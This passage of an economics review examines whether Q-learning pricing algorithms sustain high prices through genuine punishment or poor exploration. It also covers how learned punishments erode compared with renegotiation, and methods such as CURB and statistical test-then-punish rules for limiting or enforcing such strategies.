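Learning algorithms can charge high prices in markets where punishment is impossible. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai on algorithms that track only the returns to different prices and cannot punish. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among Q-learners that had no memory of past prices or optimized only for current profit.

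Calvano and colleagues (2023) call high prices spurious collusion when the firms have missed an opportunity to earn more by undercutting. In genuine collusion, firms keep prices high because they expect their rivals to retaliate if they undercut.

Calvano and colleagues traced the difference to how the algorithms explore. Asker and colleagues had used optimistic initialisation, in which every estimate starts far above its true value. The algorithm always picks the price with the highest estimate. Each price it tries does worse than estimated, so it moves on to another until its estimates match the results. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with random exploration that gradually declines, running 1,000 simulations per setting. In the simulations, two firms sold identical goods, which cost 1 per unit to produce, to customers who would pay up to 2.

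| | Optimistic initialisation | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | well above cost | about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost |
| One period of memory, discount factor near 0 | high | competitive |
| One period of memory, high discount factor | high | high, with over 80% of monopoly profit |

Rivals punished forced undercuts when high prices had come from random exploration, but not when they had come from optimistic initialisation in agents with no memory or a discount factor near 0.

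Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza proposed a mechanism for high payoffs without punishment. As Calvano and colleagues explain it in a 2023 paper, two learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma, and each updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. The estimate for defection changes faster than the estimate for cooperation. With little exploration, both learners can come to rate the two actions about equally, and they then alternate between cooperating and defecting. They learn to defect if they explore more at random or start with neutral estimates.

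Other studies also point to poor learning. Den Boer and colleagues report that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested insufficient exploration as one cause of seemingly collusive prices. Asker and colleagues found that prices became competitive when their short-sighted algorithms updated the estimates for all prices at once by calculating what each price would have earned. These calculations require information about demand and assumptions about rivals. Calvano and colleagues note that Asker and colleagues assumed competitive rivals, and that the algorithms still learned genuine collusion in settings where it was possible.

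The best evidence that the price response is a punishment comes from varying the discount factor. With random exploration, firms with low discount factors learned competitive prices, and prices rose with the discount factor. The discount factor should make little difference if firms kept prices high merely because they had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used only a discount factor of 0.95, so their results don't challenge this evidence.

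Courthoud's self-punishing firms limit what one can conclude from sensitivity to the discount factor. Such a firm expects low profits after an undercut because of its own later prices, and a patient firm gives those losses more weight. The sensitivity therefore shows that a firm's estimates include losses after an undercut, but not that the rival causes all of those losses or that the firm couldn't avoid them by changing its plan.

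### Why profitable departures go unnoticed

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have their own explanation for why prices stay high. As exploration declines, the two firms spend nearly all their time around their usual prices. Their estimates for other states rest on a few visits or still equal their starting values, and the firms no longer try the plans that would correct them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept from Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in which each player's beliefs fit everything it observes in normal play but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

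They also checked that the agents' tables were large enough to represent a punishment strategy by writing two such strategies by hand in the same format of 225 states and 15 prices. One charges the Nash price while the rival's last price is too low, then forgives. The other punishes permanently, using its own last price as a record that punishment has begun. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods. The learners could therefore have represented a clear punishment rule, but training produced irregular tables.

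The rest of the table was probably partly trained, at least in the original experiment, where the 20 or so random updates per estimate reduced the starting value's weight to only about 3%. But most of these updates came early, when the rival was also choosing many of its prices at random. These early estimates partly reflect how an undercut fares against a randomly pricing rival, and may be badly out of date by the end of training.

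Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their account by letting the firms choose from more prices over the same range, with training still limited to two million periods. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They expected this decline because the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states.

On the finest grids, with 100 or 200 prices, the agents may have learned almost nothing, which would be a simpler explanation for the results. With 200 prices, each table has eight million entries, four times the number of training periods, so most entries never change. In the original experiment, the starting estimates were based on a rival that priced at random. The best price against such a rival is about 1.58, which corresponds to an index of 0.23. This explanation depends on whether the new experiment used the same starting estimates,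 but the near-identical results across pairs, with a standard deviation below 0.003, also fit it.

Calvano and colleagues trained until policies were stable and found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. One study uses a price index and the other a profit index, but this doesn't account for the gap, since a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of only about 37%.

### Penalising retaliation during training

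If retaliation keeps prices high, then training that removes it should lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried this with a method called CURB. It has two parts, the first of which changes agent j's reward to

$$r_j' = r_j - \lambda\,\bigl\|\pi_j(\cdot\mid D_i)-\pi_j(\cdot\mid C_i)\bigr\|_{TV}.$$

Here π_j(·|D_i) is the distribution of prices that agent j charges after its rival i has undercut, π_j(·|C_i) is the distribution after the rival has cooperated, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the agent ignores what its rival did, and 1 if the agent never charges the same prices after an undercut as after cooperation. In the experiments, a price counted as an undercut if it was below the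 median of recent prices.

The second part adds made-up experiences in which the agent undercuts and its rival does not retaliate. The agent updates its estimates as if these had happened. Sivachandran and Paleja included this part because the penalty misses one case, in which both agents always charge the monopoly price whatever the other does.

In the standard two-firm market, prices fell to the Nash level:

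| Training | Prices | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.81 and 1.82 | 88% |
| Both parts of CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.3% |

A penalty of λ = 0.05 had little effect, and λ = 0.1 only partly reduced collusion. With three firms, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the profit gain close to zero. The method also brought the profit gain to zero when firms chose quantities, and reduced it substantially among deep Q-networks.

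Sivachandran and Paleja then tested the two parts separately. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. Either some high prices could persist without retaliation, or the penalty left some retaliation in place. The made-up experiences alone left collusion close to its usual level. Real losses after undercutting may have outweighed the false evidence that undercutting was safe. If so, the losses that follow an undercut influence what the agents learn, which supports a weaker form of the punishment reading. But the full method also teaches agents directly that undercutting is profitable, so the fall to Nash prices doesn't prove that retaliation alone was keeping prices high.

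Their mathematical guarantee doesn't settle whether the price response is a punishment either. They prove that, with two agents, a large enough penalty rules out every equilibrium that relies on punishment. The required λ is at least the difference between the highest and lowest possible one-period profits, which is about 0.33 in this market. So if the agents' rewards were the plain profits, the guarantee doesn't cover the successful runs with λ = 0.2. The analysis also assumes that colluding Q-learners have learned a punishment equilibrium, which is the claim in dispute.

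### Conflicting findings and differing definitions

Many of the opposing statements reflect different definitions of collusion. Calvano and colleagues (2023) test for genuine collusion with a one-period undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that no departure be profitable, including one planned over many periods. Most of their pairs meet the first standard but not the second, and they describe the deterrence in these pairs as incomplete. A price war can punish an undercutting firm, in the sense of lowering its later profits, and still fail to deter a better-planned departure.

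Courthoud's blind agents raise a similar question. They would count as colluding under Harrington's definition, which requires strategies that reward a firm for keeping to high prices and punish it for departing from them. But the undercutter's punishment comes only from its own strategy, and a rival could do nothing to deter the undercutting.

den Boer and colleagues also apply a different standard of success. They argue that one should judge an algorithm by the firm's actual objective, and that Q-learning can perform very poorly by this measure. Calvano and colleagues mostly judge the policies after learning has finished. Both can be right, because an algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach profitable prices, and a firm that discounts future profits may not find the wait worthwhile.

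Some disagreements are about facts. Calvano and colleagues say that Q-learners systematically learn collusive strategies, while den Boer and colleagues found that they do not when only two prices are available. The studies also report very different outcomes with 100 prices, probably because the amount of training differed. The most important conflict is about equilibrium. About half of the original sessions passed Calvano and colleagues' check, but only one of the 1,024 new pairs passed the full calculation. If the original check searched over complete plans, these results contradict each other. Researchers could investigate this by running the full calculation on many pairs trained to the original stopping rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have so far tested five.

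## How learned punishments weaken, and how far this resembles renegotiation

Two agents that have learned an effective punishment can lose it as they continue to learn. An agent that retaliates may learn that forgiving earns more reward. If nobody defects for a long time, the agents also get no practice at punishing, and later updates can change the punishment by accident. Farrell and Maskin objected to some punishments because the players would agree to cancel them. Learning agents can lose a punishment without agreeing to, and the punishments they are most likely to lose are partly different from the ones players would agree to cancel.

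### The punisher's incentive

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when one defects by mistake. If the victim retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, the players take turns exploiting each other. The victim then earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted average of 5/1.9 ≈ 2.63 a round. If the victim forgives, cooperation resumes at once and the victim earns 4 a round.

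The table gives the victim's options under four strategies in the round after a single defection. Each payoff is a discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ to give an average per round. A victim that forgives alone cooperates in that round and then returns to its strategy.

| Strategy, used by both | Victim punishes | Victim forgives alone | Both skip the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.63 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
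| Win-stay lose-shift | 3.70 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Permanent trigger | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4.00 |
| Penance | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

An independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, so its updates depend on the first two columns of payoffs, and further learning favours forgiveness only under tit-for-tat. Players who can talk compare the first column with the last, so they would also cancel the punishments of win-stay lose-shift and the permanent trigger.

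Under win-stay lose-shift, an offender that has just earned 5 defects again. If the victim cooperates in that round, it gets 0 and still has to punish a round later. The offender faces the same choice, because the victim is about to defect. Each player's best reply is to carry out the punishment, although both would gain if they both skipped it. If they return to win-stay lose-shift afterwards, a player gains by cooperating in the punishment round only if the other cooperates there with a probability of about 0.69 or more. Below that, small separate updates push both players back towards defecting.

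The penance passes both tests, but agents can use it only if they remember at least two rounds. When the offender cooperates while the victim defects, an agent that remembers only the last round can't tell this penance from a new defection by the victim. Tit-for-tat players have only one round of memory, so they answer each retaliation as if it were a new offence.

### From forgiveness to defection

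The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate unconditionally, but a partner can then earn 5 a round by always defecting. Learning moves towards unconditional cooperation gradually, so the threat of punishment can weaken for some time before it fails.

Suppose both players respond only to the other's last move. Let g be a player's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely it is to cooperate after the other has cooperated than after the other has defected. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an unconditional cooperator. If the victim has responsiveness g₁ and its partner g₂, forgiving instead of retaliating changes the victim's discounted payoff by

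$$\frac{4\gamma g_2-1}{1-\gamma^2 g_1g_2}.$$

The numerator combines the 1 that the victim loses now by cooperating with the 4γg₂ it gains from extra cooperation in the next round. Dividing by the denominator adds the later effects of the same choice. For two tit-for-tat players, the formula gives 2.6/0.19 = 13.7, the difference between 40 for forgiving and 26.3 for retaliating.

Whether a player benefits from forgiving depends only on its partner's responsiveness, g₂. It benefits when g₂ is above 1/(4γ), or 0.278, which is also the level above which the partner's threat deters defection. Each player therefore has a reason to give up its own threat as long as the other keeps one.

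The incentive to forgive shrinks as both players' responsiveness approaches 0.278, and two identical players would stop there. Small differences between players grow, however. Suppose that player A's responsiveness is 0.5 and player B's is 0.4. The numerator is 0.44 for A, which faces the more forgiving partner, and 0.80 for B, so B's incentive to forgive further is nearly twice as strong as A's. B's responsiveness falls below 0.278 first, and from then on A gains by defecting.

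Policy-gradient learners would probably lose cooperation faster than they lost the threat of punishment. While both are cooperating, B learns to forgive only in the rare rounds that follow a defection, whereas A learns to defect in rounds that follow cooperation, which are most rounds. Cooperation might therefore look stable for a long time and then break down suddenly.

This calculation leaves out exploration noise, longer memories and neural network errors. But Aghajohari and colleagues observed the first stage when further training made their always-cooperating LOQA agents less likely to retaliate.

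### Punishments that nobody uses

While nobody defects, players have no incentive to forgive or punish. A tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator both earn 4 a round against tit-for-tat, so neither learning nor selection favours one over the other. Random changes can then replace retaliators with unconditional cooperators, a process biologists call neutral drift.

As unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, the population's behavior and earnings stay the same until defecting becomes profitable. In a large population, a player who always defects earns a discounted total of 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against a tit-for-tat player, while the others earn 40. Defecting is therefore profitable only once unconditional cooperators make up more than 72% of the population.

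Occasional mistakes favor this drift among tit-for-tat players, because they leave an unconditional cooperator better off than a retaliator. They work against it among win-stay lose-shift players, because a player that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund named this as one of win-stay lose-shift's advantages over tit-for-tat.

Whether an unused punishment lasts also depends on how the agent stores its policy. In a Q-learning table, the estimates for a state change only when the agent visits that state, so an unused punishment stays the same. In a neural network, as Frick notes, changing a single parameter alters the estimates for every state and price. Training on rounds in which both firms charge their usual prices can therefore change how an agent would respond to an undercut.

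Many deep learning agents draw training examples from a store of past experience called a replay buffer, which gives them some protection against forgetting how to punish. While the buffer holds earlier price wars, the network continues to train its response to them. Once Frick's pricing agents had learned to punish, they tended to keep that ability until identical experiences had completely filled the buffer, so it seems to have lasted about as long as the examples of price wars did.

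Agents trained with a replay buffer may not learn to punish at all. Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, trained deep Q-networks in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent kept its last 2,000 experiences and trained on random batches of 128. After a million periods, the agents mostly charged 1.47 or 1.51, close to the Nash price. Each network chose the same price in all 225 states, so it could not react to an undercut. When Han forced one agent to change its price for a period, both immediately returned to their usual prices.

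Han attributes this to the random sampling. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent learns from each experience as it happens, while its rival's policy is still much the same. Random sampling mixes recent experiences with older ones that may no longer reflect the rival's policy. It also gives a single undercut little weight, since one experience among 2,000 appears in only about 6% of batches. When Han's agents trained on the latest 128 experiences instead, their prices rose slightly above 1.51 but stayed well below the 1.78 typical of ordinary Q-learners.

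These agents never learned to punish, so the experiment is better evidence about how punishment is learned than about how it is forgotten. Replay alone can't explain the result, because Frick's agents also trained on stored batches and some of them learned to punish. Frick's agents had to explore throughout training, whereas Han's explored less over time. The two studies also used different learning algorithms, and Frick's agents could set any price in the range, while Han's chose from 15 prices.

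In another of Han's experiments, each agent kept experience only from periods in which its profit was no higher than its rival's. Both agents settled on a price of 1.79 within 375,000 periods, and neither punished an undercut. A pair that has forgotten how to punish may also keep charging the same prices, so an experimenter has to force one agent to undercut the other to detect the loss.

### Measuring the loss during training

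Frick ran such a test at five points in training. The share of unprofitable undercuts rose from 29% (95% confidence interval 23% to 36%) after 30,000 periods to 36% after 50,000, a modest rise compared with the uncertainty.

These figures pool all the agents at each checkpoint, so they can't separate pairs that lost a punishment from pairs that never had one. They also count unprofitable undercuts rather than measuring how severely the rival retaliated. Frick found that punishments too weak to make an undercut unprofitable did not get stronger with more learning.

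Calvano and colleagues, Werner, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their algorithms only after training had ended. In the original experiment, random exploration had almost ceased by the time training stopped, so there were few undercuts from which either algorithm could have learned to forgive. A table that stays the same under these conditions might still change if exploration continued.

An experimenter could test this more directly by continuing to train one pair that punishes, with some exploration, and forcing the same departure at regular intervals. Each time, they would record the partner's response and the departing agent's loss. Training a second copy of the pair without exploration would help separate learned forgiveness from accidental forgetting.

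### Erosion and renegotiation compared

Renegotiation and the erosion of learned punishments both arise because punishing can hurt the punisher. Renegotiation requires both players to agree, so both must expect to gain, whereas erosion requires only one agent whose own payoff rises when it forgives. Win-stay lose-shift shows the difference most clearly, because players who could talk would cancel its punishment, while separate learners have a reason to keep it.

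Some training methods change both players at once, which is a form of joint consent. Lee and colleagues trained their DUOS rule partly on the average payoff of two copies of itself, and any change to the rule applied to both copies. If both were using win-stay lose-shift, skipping the punishment together would raise their average payoff from 3.70 to 4.00, so training could remove a punishment that separate learners would keep.

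Renegotiation also differs from learning in what players foresee. In Farrell and Maskin's argument, a player knows before defecting that the other will agree not to punish, so the threat never deters defection. An independent learner discovers that a threat has gone only by defecting and going unpunished.

Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. After mutual cooperation, its estimates are 40 for cooperating and 37.4 for defecting. The partner then stops retaliating. Each unpunished defection raises the estimate for defecting slightly, and it takes 25 such defections for the estimate to pass 40. If the learner defects at random in 1% of rounds, that will take about 2,500 rounds. Until then, a threat that the partner would no longer carry out still deters defection.

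Renegotiation is also much faster than erosion, since two players can cancel a punishment in a single conversation. Erosion takes many defections for the victim to learn to forgive, and many more for the partner to learn that it can exploit this. A harsh, rarely used punishment may therefore last beyond the period the agents' owners care about, even if learning would eventually remove it.

Both players gain at first, whether a punishment weakens through learning or is renegotiated away. If a tit-for-tat victim forgives, its own average payoff rises from 2.63 to 4, and the offender's from 2.37 to 4. The victim loses later, once the other agent has learned to defect. Players who renegotiate can foresee such losses and look for a punishment that they would not cancel, such as the penance. An independent learner's update contains no term for what its forgiveness or retaliation will teach its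 partner.

### Firms that can revise their algorithms

Firms that use pricing algorithms fall between these two cases. The algorithm reacts mechanically from day to day, but its owner can replace it. Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, studied firms that commit to algorithms in the short run. Over time, firms can discover their rivals' algorithms and revise their own. Salcedo concluded that, within certain parameter ranges, such algorithms inevitably lead to collusion.

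Lamba and Zhuk (2022) built a related model in *Pricing with algorithms*. Each of two sellers chooses a rule that sets its price in response to its rival's latest price. Prices adjust almost instantly, while chances to change the rule come at random times. A seller with such a chance can first test its rival's rule by trying each price briefly. Lamba and Zhuk compared these opportunities for revision to the constraints in theories of renegotiation.

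If sellers can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, each has four possible rules: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, copy the rival (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite of the rival. Lamba and Zhuk looked for Markov perfect equilibria, in which a seller's choice of rule depends only on its rival's current rule.

Permanent competition can't be such an equilibrium. If one seller always charges the competitive price, the other loses nothing by switching to tit-for-tat, because both still charge the competitive price for now. At its next revision, the first seller does best to adopt tit-for-tat too and begin with the monopoly price. The sellers therefore escape the price war without communicating. In Farrell and Maskin's theory, such an escape would weaken the threat of punishment. Here the threat remains effective because tit-for-tat punishes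 an undercut almost at once, long before either seller can revise its rule.

The model also gives a different answer about unconditional cooperation. Let β be the weight a seller gives to everything after the next revision. It equals μ/(μ + r), where μ is the number of revisions a year and r is the interest rate. Suppose the profits are 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a rival always charges the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts it earns 5 until the rival revises. The rival then switches to tit-for-tat, and the seller earns 1 until its own next revision restores the monopoly price. Undercutting is unprofitable if

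$$5(1-\beta)+\beta(1-\beta)+4\beta^2\;\le\;4,$$

which holds when β is at least 1/3. At an interest rate of 5%, that is one revision every 40 years. With five revisions a year, β is about 0.99, so a seller has no reason to exploit an unconditional cooperator. Lamba and Zhuk accordingly find that both tit-for-tat and always charging the monopoly price can be best replies to tit-for-tat.

Drift towards unconditional cooperation is then harmless, because the rival's next revision deters undercutting even though its current rule does not. But the seller must foresee that revision. An independent learner would discover the immediate gain of 1 from undercutting before it learned how the rival reacts. Brown and MacKay similarly point out that classic models of collusion become fragile if rivals are short-sighted. When all firms set prices at the same time, a firm can't profitably hold its price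 above the competitive level against rivals that maximise short-run profit.

How often firms revise their rules matters more when their choices can depend on the whole history of rules. In *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) report that Salcedo's main result about monopoly prices applies only as revisions become extremely rare. In an example with profits of 3, 2, 1 and 0, they found that monopoly pricing was the only subgame-perfect outcome at β = 0.4, but that many outcomes were possible at β = 0.85, including permanent competition. Permanent competition depended on long, irregular sequences of rules, which they consider unrealistic.

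With more than two prices, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit in every Markov perfect equilibrium, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. The other can earn less than that. Lamba and Zhuk constructed equilibria in which one seller enforces an unequal split by charging the competitive price after any departure from it.

### Ways to keep a punishment in place

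Freezing a policy stops erosion, because no further update can change it. The designer then has to accept the payoff lost to punishment after every mistake, but this loss is much smaller for win-stay lose-shift than for tit-for-tat. If each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, two win-stay lose-shift players still average about 3.9 a round, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.5, because in the long run their mistakes make all four outcomes equally common.

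A partner that keeps learning can still search a frozen policy for weaknesses, as Courthoud's retrained pricing algorithm did. A frozen policy also can't adapt to a new partner, and two policies frozen after separate training often fail to cooperate. Freezing commits an agent to its punishments only until its owner decides to retrain or replace it.

#### Partners that sometimes defect

Training with varied partners gives an agent continuing reasons to retaliate. Suppose an agent that remembers only the last round meets some partners that always defect and others that play tit-for-tat but defect by mistake in 1% of rounds. Forgiving a defection is the better reply only if enough of the defections come from tit-for-tat players. The partners that always defect account for most defections even when they are few, because they defect in every round. With the payoffs used here, retaliating is the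 better reply once about 3% of partners always defect.

An agent with a longer memory can distinguish a stranger that keeps defecting from a partner that defects after 50 rounds of cooperation. It can retaliate against the first and forgive the second. Training in a mixed pool of partners can therefore preserve an agent's self-defence against persistent defectors, even if the agent no longer punishes departures from established cooperation.

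Predictive Policy Improvement, one of the two methods that Weis and colleagues used in their mixed pool, retrains its network on all the data from current and earlier rounds of training. Old defections therefore stay in the data, though as a shrinking share of it, whereas a limited buffer would eventually drop them. The drawback is that old data may describe partners that have since changed. Weis and colleagues did not test whether the punishment itself survived further training.

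#### Continued exploration

Exploration can preserve the punishment in win-stay lose-shift but destroy the one in tit-for-tat. When exploration causes an accidental defection, a win-stay lose-shift player practices punishing, which is its best reply, whereas a tit-for-tat player learns to forgive. This fits Kasberger and colleagues' finding that more exploration made win-stay lose-shift more common in games where cooperation paid well.

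Exploration is also more useful in some states than in others. Frick's soft actor-critic agents have to keep a set amount of randomness on average, but they can spread it unevenly across states. They can be nearly deterministic when both charge high prices, since the best choice is clear there, and explore more after an undercut. An agent still has to reach the states that follow an undercut before it can learn anything there.

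#### Statistical tests

A programmer can also write a fixed rule that punishes only on strong evidence. This reduces mistaken punishments, which are the reason for a tit-for-tat player to forgive. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players agree to randomise between actions in fixed proportions. A single action can't show whether a player has broken such an agreement, so each player runs a statistical test on the other's actions and punishes permanently once the evidence is strong enough.

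Their first version tests after every round, using a running measure of evidence. While the other player keeps to the agreement, the measure's expected value never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts.

For example, suppose the players agree to defect at random in 10% of rounds, and one suspects that the other is defecting in 30%. The evidence starts at 1. Each defection multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each cooperation multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three defections at the start raise it to 27 and set off the punishment. But after 100 rounds with 10 defections, the agreed rate, the evidence has fallen to about 0.000009. The other player could then defect 13 times in a row without being punished.

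This example shows how a player could exploit a test by changing its behaviour partway through. Capitaine and colleagues' guarantee for the first version covers only stationary departures, in which a player's probabilities stay the same from round to round. Under that restriction, the strategies form a relaxed Nash equilibrium that ignores very unlikely histories.

The second version divides the game into batches and tests each one separately, so good behaviour in one batch can't hide defections in the next. It handles departures of any kind and gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the same relaxed sense. But it no longer limits the total risk of a false alarm. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 batches would be 63%.

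Both versions punish forever, so a false alarm can end cooperation between players who both kept the agreement. If the players could then talk or revise their rules, both could gain by resuming cooperation. The tests make unnecessary punishment rarer, but the players still need a commitment to carry out punishments.

#### Enforcing the learning algorithm

*Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (Bajaj, Das and colleagues, 2024) applies punishment to the learning process. A player breaks the rules by departing from the learning algorithm that both players are supposed to follow. The paper measures the incentive to depart with a rationality ratio, which is the highest payoff a player could get by departing divided by its payoff from following the algorithm, so a ratio of 1 means that nobody gains by departing.

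They prove that this ratio has no upper limit across games for two standard algorithms, fictitious play and regret matching. In fictitious play, a player gives the best reply to how often the other has played each action. Regret matching favours actions that would have earned more in the past.

The modified versions begin with an exploration phase in which both players learn all the payoffs, then run the standard algorithm. If one player departs from the modified algorithm in either phase, the other switches permanently to the strategy that keeps the offender's payoff as low as possible. Departing is then unprofitable as long as the offender earns no more under this punishment than it would have by following the algorithm.

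A rule of this kind could stop an agent from abandoning an agreed learning algorithm, but it would enforce whatever outcome that algorithm produces. In the prisoner's dilemma, fictitious play always defects, because defecting is the better reply to any past behaviour. The punishment would therefore enforce mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, the players would first need an algorithm that learns to cooperate.

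They would also have to see each other's actions and payoffs in every round. Bajaj and colleagues prove that without such monitoring, there are games in which no learning algorithm can keep the ratio below any fixed limit.
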